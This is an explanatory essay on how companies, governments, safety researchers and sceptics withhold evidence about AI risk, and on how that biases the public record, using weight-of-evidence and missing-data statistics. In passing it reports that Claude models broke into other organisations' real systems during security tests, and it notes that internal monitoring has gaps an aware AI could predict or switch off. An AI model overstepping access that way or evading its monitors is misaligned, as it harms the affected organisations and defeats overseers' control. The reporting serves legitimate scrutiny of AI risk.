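# Who withholds evidence about AI risk, and which way the public record is biased

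## What is kept out of the public record on AI risk, and by whom

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes periodic risk reports, which are its own assessments of how likely its models are to cause severe harm. In the public text of the August 2026 report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that an outside evaluator read, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two statements. They are compatible, because Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic's own policy treats a doubling as an early warning of runaway progress, and the public text left out the possibility that the company had already reached it.

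The public record on AI risk is everything an outsider can read and check, including papers, risk reports, test results, testimony and news reports. A filter is any rule, contract, law or habit that determines which findings get into that record. Filters remove findings selectively, so they can mislead readers, whereas random removal would only leave readers less certain. People disagree about whether these filters make the danger look larger or smaller than it would if all the findings were public.

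### What the dispute is about

People who fear a catastrophe from AI mostly fear either that somebody could use a model to do enormous harm, for instance by building a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of AI systems. Loss of control has become a more pressing worry as AI takes over the work of building AI. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In the same article, Anthropic warned of "recursive self-improvement", in which a model would develop the next model largely without human help. The fear is that each generation would then arrive sooner than the last, until the people in charge no longer have time to check what they have built and cannot stop it if it pursues goals they never intended.

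Many insiders share at least part of this fear. In July 2026 staff of the major Western AI companies, including some chief scientists and chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. They conceded in their statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark printed in his newsletter, that "it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". Sceptics think it may not accelerate progress much, because developers could run short of chips, data or ideas, and a model that excels at tidy, gradable tasks may stay poor at deciding what to try next. They also point out that a warning from a company that sells AI also serves as advertising.

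Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over facts held inside a handful of companies: how good the unreleased models are, how much faster research now goes, and what the models have done when something went wrong. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read Anthropic's private report. METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that project, called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She had not seen the unredacted text, including the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

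### The four withholders

Four groups withhold relevant material, and a few terms help describe them. A capability idea is an insight that would help someone build a more powerful AI system. An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, and capability ideas are the standard example in this field. Redaction means removing passages from a document before publishing it. A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people with clearance.

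| Who | What they hold | The reason they give | First guess at the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Capability ideas, and arguments for why powerful AI may be near | Information hazard: publication would speed up dangerous AI | Complacency, since the ideas that make the danger look close stay private |
| AI companies | Scores of unreleased models, training details, incident records, some safety techniques | Misuse and commercial sensitivity | Complacency, since bad news hurts the firm |
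| Governments | Classified test results, intelligence on foreign programmes | National security | Complacency, since the gravest findings are the likeliest to be secret |
| Sceptics | Private worries, and a worked-out case for low risk that they never write down | Often none; some find the question not worth their time | Unclear: complacency if they hide worries, alarm if they never make their case |

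In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without a public benefit to justify it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the same two reasons and lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information.

The last column of the table crudely assumes that people hide what is frightening and publish what is reassuring, and there is evidence against this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz went through the public August document and found several embarrassing facts that the company had no obligation to reveal. One was that close to a year of traffic from human-feedback contractors, about 133 million exchanges, had run without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

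Redacted information is not always important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information mattered to its conclusions except where noted. Sceptics of AI risk can also favour outside scrutiny. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Gary Marcus, who is usually sceptical of AI safety concerns, told the US Senate that independent oversight was "vital".

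### Withheld, delayed or never collected

Complaints about secrecy tend to group together several situations that affect readers differently. In the case of METR's assessment of Anthropic, the conclusion was published but evidence was withheld, so readers have to decide how far to trust the people who reached it. METR could at least say where a redaction mattered to its findings, so readers can see where the gaps are.

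Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review outright. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, outsiders would probably not have known it existed.

Evidence that is published late can still bias the record, and how much depends on how fast its subject is changing. Anthropic's August risk report came out on August 14, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and covered the state of affairs on July 15. Mowshowitz remarked that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that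 catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. That review appeared on November 5, almost four months after the date it concerned. When a quantity is rising, an old figure is too low, so delay alone makes the record understate the speed of change, even if nobody intends it to.

Some evidence stays out of the public record because nobody has collected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced those on July 30. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a batch the search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found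 nothing else as serious. For about seven months, Anthropic could not have disclosed the January break-in because no one had examined the log and the company did not know about it.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a missing safety test result was delayed or withheld, or whether the test never took place. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and in the meantime, Transformer noted, it was unclear whether the company had done any safety testing.

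### Motive and effect

Someone's reason for keeping quiet is separate from the effect on readers, though people who argue about secrecy often infer one from the other. For example, a researcher might believe that powerful AI is close and will probably end badly, and then find an idea that would bring it closer. She tells no one because she is afraid. But the idea was also her best evidence that powerful AI is close, so colleagues who never see it go on thinking that the field is further from its goal than it is, and the public record is less alarming than it would be if she had published. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, adopted a policy of this sort in 2018.

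Commercial secrecy can work the same way. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in METR's assessment by arguing that the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own work. If he is right, the missing passages contain some of the best evidence that AI research is speeding up, because a method is worth hiding from rivals only if it works. This inference is not certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, where one would look for reasons to expect a slowdown. According to his summary, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot check this.

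Withholding evidence can also make AI risk look worse than it is. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS training programme for safety researchers, lists reasons a company might withhold a safety technique that works. The technique could help the company win corporate customers or give it a head start when regulation tightens. It could also be too expensive to use, and publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. In each case, outsiders will think AI is harder to make safe than the company knows it to be. The essay also lists reasons a company might hide an unsolved problem, mainly to avoid bad publicity. Hiding such a problem leaves the public less worried than it should be.

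A single rule can bias the public record in both directions. The essay cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had grown cautious about papers that might make its Gemini models look worse than rival models, in capability or in safety. A reviewer protecting the brand has reason to block a paper on a capability Gemini lacks, which would have made AI look weaker and therefore less threatening, as well as a paper on a safety failure, which would have made it look more dangerous.

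A company may withhold a frightening preliminary result to protect its image, or because its researchers honestly expect further checks to overturn it. Either way, the result is missing from the public record.

### What counts as bias

The public record is biased if seeing all the withheld evidence would change the estimated chance of a catastrophe for a reader who has read everything public and taken it at face value. The bias is toward alarm if her estimate would fall, and toward complacency if it would rise. Her starting estimate doesn't matter, so a move from 10% to 20% and a move from 1% to 2% both indicate a bias toward complacency.

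Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its August risk report and published the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. Because the model is an Anthropic product, as it pointed out, its praise for the rest of the document should count for less than its criticisms.

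This section compares the public record with all the evidence, hidden and public, rather than with the truth. All that evidence could point the wrong way, and a record that represented it perfectly would then be unbiased but mistaken. The comparison also excludes tests that nobody has run, since they have no results to disclose, though one can still ask whether somebody avoided running them because of what they expected to find. People may also interpret the same hidden material differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it. Two careful readers could see all of that evidence and change their views in opposite directions.

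### Separate questions, possibly separate answers

"AI risk" bundles together at least four questions, and the record may lean differently on each:

- How capable are the models?
- How fast are they improving?
- How, and how often, do they misbehave?
- How well do the safeguards work?

Someone who knows only the released models may underestimate what AI can do, by an amount that depends on the measure. The August report disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic built for internal use only. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, Model 2 scored 1.5 points above the models then public, a lead Mowshowitz put at about a month of progress. Model 2 was well ahead on a test more relevant to AI building AI, which measures whether a model can diagnose research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the released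 Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

Withheld data points matter most for estimates of how fast AI is progressing, because a trend depends on its latest values. Mowshowitz argued that, with the released models alone, one could make a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. With the unreleased models included, that case fails, and the estimate of current progress rises from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9. Leaving them out creates a bias toward complacency, though not a huge one, and affects timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people at most work.

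It is harder to tell which way the public record on misbehaviour is biased. Companies have published incidents that no outsider could have discovered, but they may have left out the worst ones. Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Claude's review gives some reason to question that presumption. In it, Claude wrote that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative about alignment (whether a model's aims match what its makers intend), though "informative" could mean either reassuring or worrying. The Next Web quotes the review's argument that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

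Secrecy about safeguards has a protective purpose that it lacks elsewhere, because publishing the gaps in a monitoring system would make it easier to evade. Anthropic acknowledges in its public report that its monitoring of internal AI use misses some activity in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could predict, and that there are simple ways to switch it off. Readers therefore know that weaknesses exist, but they have to guess how serious they are and how much any unpublished techniques improve safety. The unpublished details of the weaknesses could make the systems riskier than they appear, while unpublished techniques could make them safer, and the public record doesn't show which effect is larger.

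## How withholding shifts the apparent weight of evidence

A company that withholds findings about both the flaws in its safeguards and the techniques that would fix them biases the public record in opposite directions. Working out which bias is stronger requires measuring how much each missing finding would have changed a reader's beliefs. British codebreakers used a suitable measure during the Second World War. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good, who was one of them, credits Alan Turing with the idea behind it.

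### The weight of a finding

Take two hypotheses, that the risk of a catastrophe from AI is high and that it is low. The weight of a finding is

w = ln [ P(finding | high risk) / P(finding | low risk) ]

where P(finding | high risk) is the probability of getting that finding if the risk is high. Alarming findings have positive weights and reassuring ones have negative weights. The ratio in the brackets, called the Bayes factor, is the number by which a reader should multiply her odds. Because w is its logarithm, she can add weights instead of multiplying factors.

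Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die as from the fair one, so rolling a six has a weight of ln 2, about 0.69, in favour of loading. Any other roll is four fifths as likely from the loaded die, which gives a weight of about −0.22. Someone who hides a single six therefore removes about as much evidence as someone who hides three other rolls.

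The weights of separate findings can simply be added only if the findings are independent, both if the risk is high and if it is low. Evidence about AI often isn't independent. If ten articles describe the same break-in by an AI model, the first provides nearly all the evidence, and a reader who misses the other nine loses very little. The model below assumes independence. When findings aren't independent, a hidden one matters only for what it would add to the published ones.

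Now let finding i have weight wᵢ and a probability qᵢ of reaching the public record. A reader with access to everything would add up all the weights. A reader who takes the published findings as all there is adds up only those, and on average she gets Σqᵢwᵢ. The difference is her expected error:

expected error = −Σ(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

A negative error means that the record is biased toward complacency, and a positive one means that it is biased toward alarm.

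Many people do seem to read this way. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers that agreed with their guess and usually held back those that didn't. Participants knew this rule. In one round they saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. They should have answered 110 to allow for the two unseen low numbers, but the median answer was 120. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, though an on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut participants' neglect of them by about half. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong evidence that people neglect unseen data, in an investment game where players learned from other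 people's results. Professional readers of AI risk reports may be more careful, but their task is harder because nobody has told them how the evidence was selected.

### A hundred findings and two filters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all the evidence on AI risk consists of 100 findings, 60 alarming and 40 reassuring. Each has a weight of 0.1 in one direction or the other, which changes the odds by only about a tenth. Together they have a net weight of 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, so a reader who started with a 10% chance that the risk is high would end at 45% after seeing them all.

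Company reviewers let through half of the alarming findings and three quarters of the reassuring ones, which leaves 30 of each. The evidence looks evenly balanced, so the reader's estimate stays at 10%. The reviewers have hidden 30 alarming findings, with a total weight of 3, and 10 reassuring ones, with a total weight of −1, so her error is −2.

Then some sceptics decide the topic isn't worth their time and never write up a third of the remaining reassuring findings. This leaves 30 alarming findings and 20 reassuring ones in the public record. That happens to match the true ratio of 60 to 40, because the reviewers and sceptics have together kept out half of each kind. But with half the evidence missing, the reader's estimate only reaches 23%.

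| What the reader sees | Alarming | Reassuring | Alarming share | Net weight | Her estimate, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 2 | 45% |
| What company reviewers let through | 30 | 30 | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| The same, after sceptics drop a third of the reassuring findings | 30 | 20 | 60% | 1 | 23% |
| The same, if sceptics drop two thirds instead | 30 | 10 | 75% | 2 | 45% |

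Whether restoring the ratio is enough depends on the question. If the findings are 100 trials of the same safeguard, the reader wants the failure rate, and 30 failures out of 50 give her the right one. If they are separate pieces of evidence about a single hypothesis, she needs their combined weight, and 30 against 20 is a weaker case than 60 against 40, so her estimate of the risk is still too low and the record is still biased toward complacency.

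### When opposed filters cancel

The error in the sum disappears only if the filters together remove the same weight from each side. In the example, 30 reassuring findings would have to be hidden along with the 30 alarming ones, as in the last row of the table. The reader's estimate is then right, although the visible evidence is more lopsided than the full evidence. Nothing makes real filters balance in this way, because a lawyer protecting a trade secret and a sceptic who doesn't bother to write a paper act independently of each other.

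The match has to be in weight, not number. A single classified test result that is 20 times more likely if the risk is high has a weight of 3, as much as 30 of the small findings in the example.

For the same reason, the number of groups withholding each kind of evidence doesn't determine which way the record is biased. Three of the four groups seem at first to hide mainly alarming material, but the record could still be biased toward alarm. Suppose those three each remove 5% of the alarming findings that reach them, while the fourth removes half of the reassuring ones. About 51 alarming findings and 20 reassuring ones would survive, raising the net weight toward alarm from 2 to 3.1.

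Even when omissions on the two sides cancel out, they make estimates less precise. An estimated failure rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if it comes from 50 trials, compared with 5 points from 100. The net weight of the evidence also becomes less precise, because the errors cancel only on average. If chance decides which findings get through in the last row of the table, the net weight will typically miss 2 by about 0.47 in either direction, which would put the reader's estimate at 34% or 57% instead of 45%.

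Two opposed censors leave the reader much worse informed than two opposed advocates. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) explains that in theory, an adversarial trial brings out all the evidence because either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece. With two censors, a finding gets out only if neither wants to stop it.

### Correcting for a known filter

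Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that removed the data. Statisticians still use categories that go back to that paper. Data are missing completely at random if every item has the same chance of being lost, as when a weighing scale runs out of batteries, an example from *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the analyst can see. A company might publish fewer of its results on biological weapons than on coding, but ignore how the tests came out when choosing what to publish within each topic. A reader could then consider each topic separately. Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the hidden content, as when reviewers hold back a test result because the model failed.

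Most of the filters on AI risk probably belong in that last category. For someone updating her beliefs, Rubin also required that how the filter works be unrelated to what she wants to learn. That condition fails if companies become more secretive as their models become more dangerous, because their silence is then evidence of danger.

Even when a reader can't ignore how evidence was filtered, she may be able to correct for it if she knows the rule. Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, though you don't know which side. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he chose to report those three flips before seeing any results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

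A reader who knows the publication rates can correct the published counts by dividing each by its rate. In the example, company reviewers let through 30 alarming findings at a rate of one half, which implies 60 originally, and 30 reassuring ones at three quarters, which implies 40. If she knows only that an alarming finding is two thirds as likely to be published as a reassuring one, she can still recover the ratio. Dividing the 30 alarming findings by two thirds gives 45, against 30 reassuring ones, so 60% of the findings were alarming. But she can't recover the totals, so she doesn't know how strong the evidence is as a whole.

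Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, show how to estimate such relative rates for scientific journals. One of their methods compares original studies with their replications. If a study's result had no effect on whether it got published, a large original effect paired with a small replication effect would be as common as the reverse. An excess of one type of pair shows how strongly the original result affected publication. In experimental economics and psychology, they estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times likelier to be published than insignificant ones. In research on mass deworming, by contrast, studies that found no significant effect on children's weight seemed likelier to be included in the pooled analysis, although the data were too noisy to rule out that significance made no difference.

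The replication method works only if researchers publish the repeat studies whatever they show. For AI risk, the nearest equivalent would be an outside evaluator who reruns a company's tests and is free to publish every result.

Pollsters have tried borrowing the correction from an earlier case. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, set out a formula for the error in a survey average:

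error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the spread of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. The formula also fits the 100 findings. After company review, f is 0.6, σ is 0.49 and ρ is −0.25, which gives the ten-point error in the alarming share. Once the sceptics have dropped out too, ρ is zero, so a correlation of zero can mean that two large distortions have offset each other.

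Very small correlations can cause large errors when the sample is a small part of the population. In surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between responding and voting for Trump (ρ) was only about −0.005, yet Craiu and colleagues report that 2.3 million responses would have predicted Trump's vote no better than a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) used the 2016 correlation to correct a survey of 60,000 people before the 2024 election. The typical error in Trump's estimated share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both years, and Chooi warns that it may not stay so. To do the same for AI risk, someone would need past cases in which outsiders compared the withheld evidence with what was published, and the way evidence is withheld would have to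 stay roughly the same. Company disclosure policies probably change faster than voters' willingness to answer polls.

### Bounds when the filter is unknown

Suppose the reader sees the 30 alarming and 20 reassuring findings and knows that 50 others exist, but not what they contain. If the hidden findings are all reassuring, the alarming share is 30%. If they are all alarming, it is 80%. The economist Charles Manski, who has spent decades developing this kind of reasoning, shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that the gap between the bounds always equals the share of the data that is missing. More data of the same kind won't narrow it. With 1,000 findings, half of them hidden and the same mix among the visible ones, the range would still be 30% to 80%.

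The bounds on the sum of the weights are nearly useless. The 50 hidden findings could add anything from −5 to 5 to the visible net weight of 1, so a reader who started at 10% could end up anywhere between 0.2% and 98%. Polls have the same problem. Chooi cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski in which a poll's reported error of about 3% became about 49% once they allowed for not knowing how non-respondents leaned. The statistician William Cochran helped propose an early version of this worst-case reasoning in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting numbers were too large to be useful. Manski defends wide bounds as an honest account of how little can be concluded from the data without further assumptions.

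The usual approach is to assume that the hidden findings resemble the visible ones. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, calls this "an untestable assumption", though in this example it gives the correct share, 60%. For readers who must name one figure without assuming anything, Manski suggests the midpoint, here 55%, which can't be wrong by more than 25 points.

Weaker assumptions narrow the range less but are easier to defend. Someone who believes that the filters mostly hide bad news might assume that the unseen findings are at least as alarming as the visible ones, which puts the share between 60% and 80%. The opposite assumption puts it between 30% and 60%. People on both sides can agree about all 50 visible findings, so they need to argue about what the filters hide.

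A reader can also combine sources with different gaps. Manski gives the example of three doctors with incomplete records, whose patients' survival rates must lie within 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, respectively. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%. The first doctor's range is the narrowest, but it doesn't affect this result. A reader could combine the records of several AI developers in the same way if she assumed that their models misbehave equally often, which the developers would probably dispute.

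All of these bounds depend on knowing that 50 findings are missing. Outsiders can sometimes get such a count from preregistration, in which researchers announce a study before they run it. Visible redactions also help, but outsiders can't count reviews that a company quietly vetoes. If they can't put a limit on the number of hidden findings, the alarming share could be almost anything.

### Conclusions without their evidence

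Much of what outsiders know about AI risk is only partly public. They have someone's conclusion but not the evidence for it, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

A conclusion can itself be evidence, but its weight depends on how its author reached it. *The Bottom Line*, the essay that precedes Yudkowsky's piece on filtered evidence, compares two people who write down which of two boxes contains a diamond. The essay treats a curious inquirer's conclusion as evidence about the diamond, because she would have written something else if the signs had been different. A hired arguer's conclusion could look identical on paper, but it is evidence only of which box's owner paid more.

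Suppose an assessor reads all 100 findings and publishes only her verdict, that the risk is high. If such verdicts are right 88% of the time, this one has a weight of 2, the same as the full evidence. But the reader may suspect that she would have written the same thing whatever she found. If they put the chance of that at one in fifty, the weight falls to 1.9, and at one in five, it falls to 1.1. The reader can't tell from the verdict alone which estimate is closer, so they may easily trust it too much or too little. If the assessor also published the evidence, the reader could check her reasoning and wouldn't have to guess at her motive.

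Even an honest verdict is easy to misuse, because the assessor based it partly on the 50 findings that are already public. A reader who ignores the verdict stays at 23%. If she adds its full weight of 2 to the weight of 1 she already gave the public findings, she counts those findings twice and arrives at 69%. She gets the correct answer, 45%, by using the verdict's weight in place of the weight she gave the public findings.

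## Safety researchers who keep ideas private

Some safety researchers publish neither their evidence nor their conclusions, because they fear that their findings would help someone build a more powerful AI system. Readers may then not know that the evidence exists, whereas an assessor who publishes only a verdict at least lets them know that it does.

### Why safety research can be an information hazard

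Safety researchers study how AI learns and pursues goals, and their findings may also help others make it more capable. Publishing them could then speed up AI development and leave less time to solve the safety problems. Nobody can tell at the outset which findings will have this effect.

Nate Soares (2018), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used two examples from mathematics to explain why it is hard to know whether to publish safety research. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how far rounding errors could have thrown off the answer. It makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. If safety insights are like that, researchers should spread them widely. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but researchers drew on it heavily when they invented the systems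 that can. If safety insights are more like probability theory, publishing them may speed up dangerous AI years later, in ways the researchers didn't foresee. Soares found both possibilities plausible and concluded that MIRI should delay its releases, potentially for a very long time.

### Two policies

Soares announced a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific benefit to safety. He didn't say who would make that decision.

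Fear of helping AI developers was only part of his reasoning. He thought MIRI's early ideas were too half-formed to be much use to anyone else, and compared them to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Writing for outsiders also took time away from research. Researchers had also been shying away from lines of thought they suspected might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed beforehand to keep the discussions private. The new policy let them pursue an idea and tell their colleagues about it before working out whether it was safe to publish.

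MIRI has many reasons not to publish a result, so an outsider can't infer much about how dangerous it is from the fact that it is unpublished. Someone at MIRI may have feared it, or the researchers may not have had time to write it up. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback from outside scientists, and he called these drawbacks substantial.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is narrower and much more detailed. Conjecture, an AI safety company, restricted only information that could speed up progress toward human-level AI. The policy expressly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Restricted information includes new code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a training technique that someone else has published, because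 disclosing this would draw attention to the technique.

Each project is secret, private or public. Only the people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a looser group, such as the staff of Conjecture and a partner organisation, may know about a private one. An "appointed infohazard coordinator", at the time the company's head, Connor Leahy, has access to everything. The rules for changing a project's status are lopsided:

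| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| A new project starts as secret | Anyone may ask, and the coordinator accepts by default |
| Secret to private | Every member of the project, and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader |

Conjecture used a calculation to justify keeping the lists short. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will. The same arithmetic also makes publication less likely. If a project has six members who would each independently agree to publish 90% of the time, all six would agree only 53% of the time, and the outsiders would still have to approve.

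The policy can also hide findings that aren't hazardous. Everything connected with a secret project is secret unless its members have agreed in writing to an exception, so a discouraging safety result stays hidden along with any training trick found in the same project. Staff should share restricted information by word of mouth where they can, which may leave little to release if the company later decides to publish. Ideally, nobody without a need to know learns how many secret projects exist, and without that number readers can't put a limit on how much evidence is missing. Staff must admit that they are keeping secrets if someone asks them directly. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, including senior leaders.

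### Arguments that go unanswered

Such policies most obviously hide signs that powerful AI is close. They also stop people from correcting public mistakes, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out in 2019 using a hypothetical example.

Alice won't discuss biological catastrophes in public because terrorists might learn from her to prefer biological weapons. Somebody who thinks her worries are overblown writes an article arguing that these weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures are a waste of money. Alice knows the article is wrong, but to show why, she would have to list the steps of an attack. She thinks that would be worse than letting the public believe something false, so she doesn't reply. Readers see a confident argument that the risk is low and no rebuttal, which shifts the public record toward understating the risk.

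The commenter was responding to an essay by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who doubted that human-level AI was near. Taylor had said that she would have written a very different essay, or none at all, if she had found merit in the technical arguments for short timelines. If people who find those arguments convincing tend to keep quiet, published essays will be disproportionately sceptical, however good the private arguments are.

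Something close to the Alice example happened in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an essay about AI and biological weapons by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023). A reader asked which steps in making such a weapon are hard, and whether an AI tutor would help with them. A researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, replied that an AI could handle the questions a newcomer to a laboratory would otherwise ask a senior graduate student, and that materials and equipment are easier to get than many people suppose. The researcher declined to go into more detail, saying that a public forum was a bad place to explain why doing harm with biology might be easier than people think. A biologist in the same discussion wrote that there were very good reasons for not making the detailed cases public.

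All of this produces complacency only if Alice is right. If her private argument is flawed, the public isn't missing anything true, but nobody outside her circle can point out the flaw to her. Another SecureBio employee acknowledged in the same discussion that someone who has misread an example that seems too dangerous to share "is still wrong".

### Claims that nobody can check

Taylor's essay was about the opposite danger. She described an unnamed AI organisation that claimed human-level AI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of the reasons for thinking so were secret because revealing them would bring the date closer. A colleague admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove, and Taylor thought dishonesty was the most likely explanation. She attributed more of it to motivated reasoning than to deliberate lying, and noted that it is easier to raise money by promising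 results soon.

A claim like this is almost no evidence of risk if the organisation would have made it whether or not it had good reasons. People who accept it anyway become more worried than the evidence warrants, and critics have no stated reasons to rebut. Progress since 2019 has made the 20-year forecast look far more reasonable than Taylor allowed. That doesn't show the secret reasons were good, because someone could have reached the same forecast by extrapolating from published results.

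Taylor also reported that a respected figure in AI safety had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments at all, on the grounds that making people think them through might speed up AI. She was a sceptic, so following this advice would have removed a case for *low* risk from the public record. When people treat a whole subject as hazardous, they lose some reassuring arguments along with the alarming ones. (Taylor and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed about which way the pressures on forecasters push overall.)

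Keeping reasons secret matters more when someone wants to base a law on them. In 2023, people were debating whether governments should restrict open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The Centre for the Governance of AI had published a paper arguing that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release this way, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. 1a3orn followed up every citation they could find for the claim about biological weapons.

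The best evidence came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was small but might become serious within two or three years. Anthropic published this judgement without the supporting data, so readers couldn't tell how small the effect was, or whether the experts had spent as long trying to find the same information online.

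Most of the other evidence led back to a single experiment, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them relevant information, but the experiment had no comparison group using a search engine. The result would probably have been about the same whether or not chatbots add to the danger, so it is almost worthless as evidence. In 1a3orn's view, nothing in the chain of citations could have shown that open models were safe, except perhaps the Anthropic data that outsiders couldn't see.

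Several readers objected that the policy paper was about future models, and that one of its footnotes disclaimed any view that existing models were already too risky. A later SecureBio study also lacked a search-engine group. One of its co-authors conceded that the study didn't show that current open models increase the risk, but maintained that more capable ones would. A SecureBio employee added that researchers in this field often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share. People who read only the published papers will therefore misunderstand why these researchers believe what they do.

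Someone replied that an organisation with secret evidence should meet a much higher standard if it wants laws passed based on it. They said its public reasoning should be easy to follow and possible to falsify, and it should pay trusted opponents to work with it. The SecureBio employee answered that democracies already base laws about spying and nuclear secrets on intelligence that voters can't see. Another reader brought up the Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

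The precedents support both sides, but the demand for paid opponents seems right to both methodological critics and defenders of secrecy, because a hostile reviewer could look for flaws without revealing anything to terrorists. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects people to put biological questions to AI agents that use specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Most of those tools are open-source and lack guardrails. Comparing a chatbot with a search engine would then no longer be enough to settle how much AI helps.

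### Publishing a probability without the reasons

Someone who keeps her reasons secret can still publish how much those reasons changed her view. Another comment in the 2019 discussion proposed that people state their probabilities for when powerful AI will arrive and what share of their reasoning they are withholding.

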